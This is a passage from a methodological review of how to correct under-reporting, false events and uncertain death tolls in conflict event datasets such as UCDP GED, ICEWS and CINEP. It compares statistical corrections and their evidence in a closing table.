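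For Colombia, Bagozzi and colleagues studied attacks on civilians by rebels and paramilitaries in each municipality and year from 2000 to 2009. They kept only events reported by Reuters or the Spanish agency EFE to have two comparable sources, so the counts are far below those of the full datasets. They could check the results against records from the research centre CINEP, which Stundal and colleagues also used.

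| | UCDP GED | ICEWS | CINEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality-years with a recorded attack | 224 | 308 | 1,029 |
| Total implied by the agencies' overlap | about 720 | about 720 | – |

The overlap calculation closes much of the gap and gives the same number for both datasets. CINEP's list is still over 40 percent longer, and CINEP must have missed some attacks too, so the agreement between the datasets does not confirm the number. The two-source model with constant miss rates estimates that the agencies missed between 62 and 87 percent of violent municipality-years, while a comparison with CINEP puts the share between 93 and 97 percent. Some of this difference comes from misplaced events and from CINEP's inclusion of attacks that killed nobody. The rest is probably because the agencies tend to cover the same accessible places and large attacks, which violates the model's assumption that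 they miss events independently.

The flexible version of the model found a plausible pattern. In both datasets, forested municipalities had more missing attacks according to EFE's reports, and the estimated effect of forest on violence was several times larger than in the uncorrected model.

The correction did not improve predictions in the one place where an independent list of attacks, CINEP, exists to test them. Against that list, the constant version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.67 with GED and 0.66 with ICEWS, and the flexible version scored slightly lower, at 0.67 and 0.65. Bagozzi and colleagues do not give a score for the uncorrected model, but it would almost certainly have been about the same as the constant version's. The constant correction raised the effects of forest and population by nearly equal proportions, which left the ranking of municipalities almost unchanged.

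### Keeping the reports separate

Coders also lose information when they combine several reports of one event into a single row. Cook and Weidmann, in *Lost in Aggregation*, reviewed 11 datasets on protest and violence. Nine used several sources, and none explained in detail how its coders reconciled them.

Their example is a protest in Osh, Kyrgyzstan, on 21 March 2005. Nine news reports covered it, and coding the event as a single row hides the disagreement between them. Their estimates of crowd size ranged from 200 to "several thousand". One report described security forces using physical force, three mentioned security forces without describing any violence, one reported that no security forces were present, and four did not mention security forces.

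Cook and Weidmann propose that projects publish one row per report. A modeller can then use a *multilevel model*, which estimates how much of the variation lies between events and how much between reports of the same event. In their simulations, the multilevel model did better than relying on one source, and better than averaging the reports whenever they disagreed substantially. A coder who always picked the most accurate report did better still, but one who did so only half the time did worse.

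They then analysed 13,600 reports on 7,890 protests in autocracies. The BBC's monitoring service reported crowds about 22 percent smaller than the Associated Press did. Protests about local issues were 40 percent smaller than national ones when measured by the highest figure for each event, but 29 percent smaller in the multilevel model, which adjusted for the source.

The same problem affects death counts that a forecaster uses as a feature. If the errors are random, the estimated effect shrinks to

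true effect × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. If E is half of V, the estimate is two thirds of the true effect. With the average of three independent reports, it would be 86 percent. Cook and Weidmann also suggest *simulation extrapolation*, in which the researcher adds extra noise to the feature, watches the effect shrink, and projects the trend back to zero noise. This works only if the reports really are independent. Ten newspapers printing one agency story count as one report.

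Separate reports would let forecasters distinguish a death toll that five observers agree on from one that rests on a single army statement. They would also supply the separate sources that the two-source estimator needs, but they would give no information about an attack that no one reported.

### Events that never happened

The models discussed so far treat every recorded event as real. Razakason and colleagues describe how Fritz and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2023 by extending *relational event models*, which estimate how often each pair of actors interacts, given factors such as rivalry and past fighting. The extended model treats the dataset as a mixture of real events, which follow these patterns, and noise, which does not. It estimates the probability that each recorded event is real.

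Suppose two enemy militias clash twice a week on average, two allied militias clash once in a hundred weeks, and false reports add three clashes per hundred weeks to each pair's record. The probability that a recorded clash is real is then 2 ÷ 2.03, or about 99 percent, for the enemies and 0.01 ÷ 0.04, or 25 percent, for the allies.

In data on the Syrian civil war, Fritz and colleagues found that ignoring false events can bias the estimated effects. The method would suit machine-coded data, where false events are common. In early warning, however, the first real clash between former allies looks just like a false event, so a forecaster who deleted improbable events would delete some of the earliest signs of a new front.

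### What UCDP's coders believe about the death tolls

Vesco and colleagues address a narrower problem, the death toll of events that UCDP has already recorded. The detailed results below come from the 2024 preprint, though the journal version appeared in 2026. After a workshop with 15 UCDP coders, they surveyed 13 of them in May and June 2023.

In the survey, coders saw a recorded toll, such as 13 deaths, and estimated how likely the true toll was to lie in each of several ranges. One coder's answers, rescaled to add up to 100 percent, put 64 percent on exactly 13, about 15 percent on fewer and about 21 percent on more. The coders answered for 19 recorded tolls between 0 and 100,000, for each type of violence, and for countries with good and bad information.

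Vesco and colleagues then looked for a distribution that matched the answers. The best match combined a spike at the recorded number with a *Gumbel distribution*, which has a long tail towards high values and is often used for extremes such as floods. For an event with ten recorded deaths, the fitted model gives a 45 percent chance that ten is correct. Otherwise it draws from a Gumbel distribution that averages 19, so the overall average is about 15. The same calculation gives these averages for other tolls.

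| Recorded deaths | Average plausible toll | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | +118% |
| 10 | 15 | +50% |
| 24 | 23 | −3% |
| 25 | 35 | +41% |
| 100 | 131 | +31% |
| 1,000 | 1,165 | +17% |

The value at 24 is odd because UCDP enters 24 when a source mentions "dozens" of deaths, and the coders suspect that journalists use the word loosely. Above roughly 23,000 recorded deaths, the model's estimate of the true toll is slightly lower than the recorded one.

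The R package uncertainUCDP can draw plausible death tolls for any UCDP event. A forecaster could train a model on many such draws instead of one fixed count, which would carry the uncertainty about the toll into the forecast.

Applied to state-based conflict from 2020 to 2022, the method raises Syria's toll by almost 60 percent and leaves Ethiopia's nearly unchanged, even though the coders regard information from Syria as good and information from Ethiopia as bad. Vesco and colleagues dropped information quality from the final model to make it easier to use, so the correction depends only on the recorded toll and the type of violence. Two districts with the same recorded events get the same correction, even if one has a radio station and the other has no road. Syria's record consists of many small events, which get large corrections, while one event with 75,340 deaths dominates Ethiopia's.

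The ranges for whole countries are also probably too narrow, because the method draws each event's error separately and the errors mostly cancel in the total. For 1,000 events with ten recorded deaths each, it would estimate about 15,000 deaths, give or take only 3 percent. The errors would not cancel if all the reports came from an army that routinely admits only half its losses.

Vesco and colleagues tested the model by leaving out one coder at a time and predicting that coder's answers. The results show that the coders broadly agree, but they could all be wrong. The coders think small tolls are usually too low. However, when Weidmann compared news-based death counts from Afghanistan with military logs, the news counts were about as likely to be too high as too low. This gives some reason to doubt the coders, though it isn't conclusive because the military may also have missed insurgent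 deaths.

The method cannot restore events that nobody reported. A cell without a recorded event keeps its zero because there is nothing to draw from. The coders said they had no knowledge of unreported deaths, and Vesco and colleagues consider the true number of such deaths unknowable in many countries.

### Borrowing information from neighbours

A method from 2025 does try to estimate unreported events, by assuming that similar places report in similar ways. Wu, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing*, split the recorded count in each area into two parts:

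log(recorded) = log(actual) + log(1 − a)

The algorithm looks for the split that best satisfies two conditions: neighbouring or similar areas should have similar miss rates, and the actual counts should follow from features such as population and income.

As with any incomplete count, the equation alone has infinitely many solutions. Assuming that neighbours are similar does not help, because doubling every actual count and halving every reporting rate leaves them just as similar. Wu and colleagues get a unique answer only if the equation for actual counts has no constant term. The estimated total violence then depends on a technical choice. For example, if the features include the logarithm of population, the estimated number of missing attacks can change when the modeller counts people in thousands rather than individually.

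In one simulated network of 50 areas, mostly with hundreds or thousands of incidents each, the estimated counts were off by about 2 percent. Conflict data are much sparser. Most grid cells have a count of zero, and the method can't take the logarithm of zero. Real reporting can also change sharply at a front line, where one district is open to the press and the next is closed.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 580,000 emergency calls in Atlanta and to reports of side effects from COVID-19 vaccines, but did not test it on conflict data. In Atlanta, it estimated the least under-reporting in prosperous areas, which they found plausible, but they had no independent count of emergencies. For the vaccine reports, it made the rates in different states more similar. That matched their assumption that the true rates should be similar, so it is only weak evidence that the corrected numbers were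 right.

### Living with the error

A forecaster who can't estimate the miss rate can still show how much it matters with a *sensitivity analysis*, by trying a range of assumptions about the error and reporting which ones change the conclusion. In 2019, Gallop and Weschle proposed a general procedure for errors that vary systematically with other variables. The simulation of missing events in the dispute over African phone coverage was one such analysis.

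A short calculation can show how much under-reporting affects a forecast. The remote district in the earlier example has recorded violence in 45 percent of months. If the dataset catches 90 percent of attacks, the actual share of months with violence is 49 percent, and if it catches 30 percent, the share is 86 percent. An aid agency could plan for that range. In the earlier pair of districts, with 0.9 and 1.35 recorded attacks a month, the first is more violent whenever its detection probability is less than two thirds of the second's. People who know both districts may be able to judge whether that is likely, even if nobody can give exact detection probabilities.

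Forecasters can also use larger areas or longer periods. This helps most with misplaced events, which is probably one reason the Afghan news data agreed better with the military logs at larger scales. The chance that a 15 km error puts an event in the wrong cell falls from 32 percent when cells are 55 km wide to 17 percent at 110 km and 9 percent at 220 km.

Larger units also make yes-or-no labels more reliable. Suppose each cell averages one attack every two months and the dataset records 30 percent of attacks.

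| Unit | Share of violent periods that the dataset shows as violent |
|---|---|
| One cell, one month | 35% |
| Four cells, one month | 52% |
| Four cells, three months | 84% |

The dataset still contains only 30 percent of the attacks, so forecasts of the number of attacks are just as far off. If one province has much worse reporting than the next, the comparison between them stays biased at any scale. Larger units also make the warning less useful, since an agency cannot use a three-month forecast for a province to decide which road to avoid next week.

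### The corrections compared

| Correction | Error it addresses | What it needs | What researchers tested it against | Evidence of better forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-source misclassification model | Missing events | A correct guess about the shape of the risk curve | Simulations, where it was often unstable | None |
| Two-source model | Missing events | Two independent sources without false events | Simulations, human rights scores in Africa, CINEP's records in Colombia | None; in Colombia it probably ranked municipalities no better than an uncorrected model |
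| Report-level models | Conflicting details | A separate record of every report | Simulations | None |
| Model of false events | Events that never happened | Regular patterns of fighting between actors | Its effect on estimates for Syria | None |
| Distributions from UCDP's coders | Wrong death tolls in recorded events | A recorded event | Other coders' opinions | None, though Vesco and colleagues propose this use |
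| Graph-based debiasing | Missing or excess events | Counts above zero, and similar reporting in similar places | Simulations | None; Wu and colleagues did not use conflict data |
| Sensitivity analysis | Any error with a plausible range | Judgement about that range | Nothing, since it does not estimate the error | Does not change the forecast, only shows its range |
| Larger areas and longer periods | Misplaced events and false zeros | Users who can accept less detail | Military logs in Afghanistan, which agreed better with the news at larger scales | None for actual violence |
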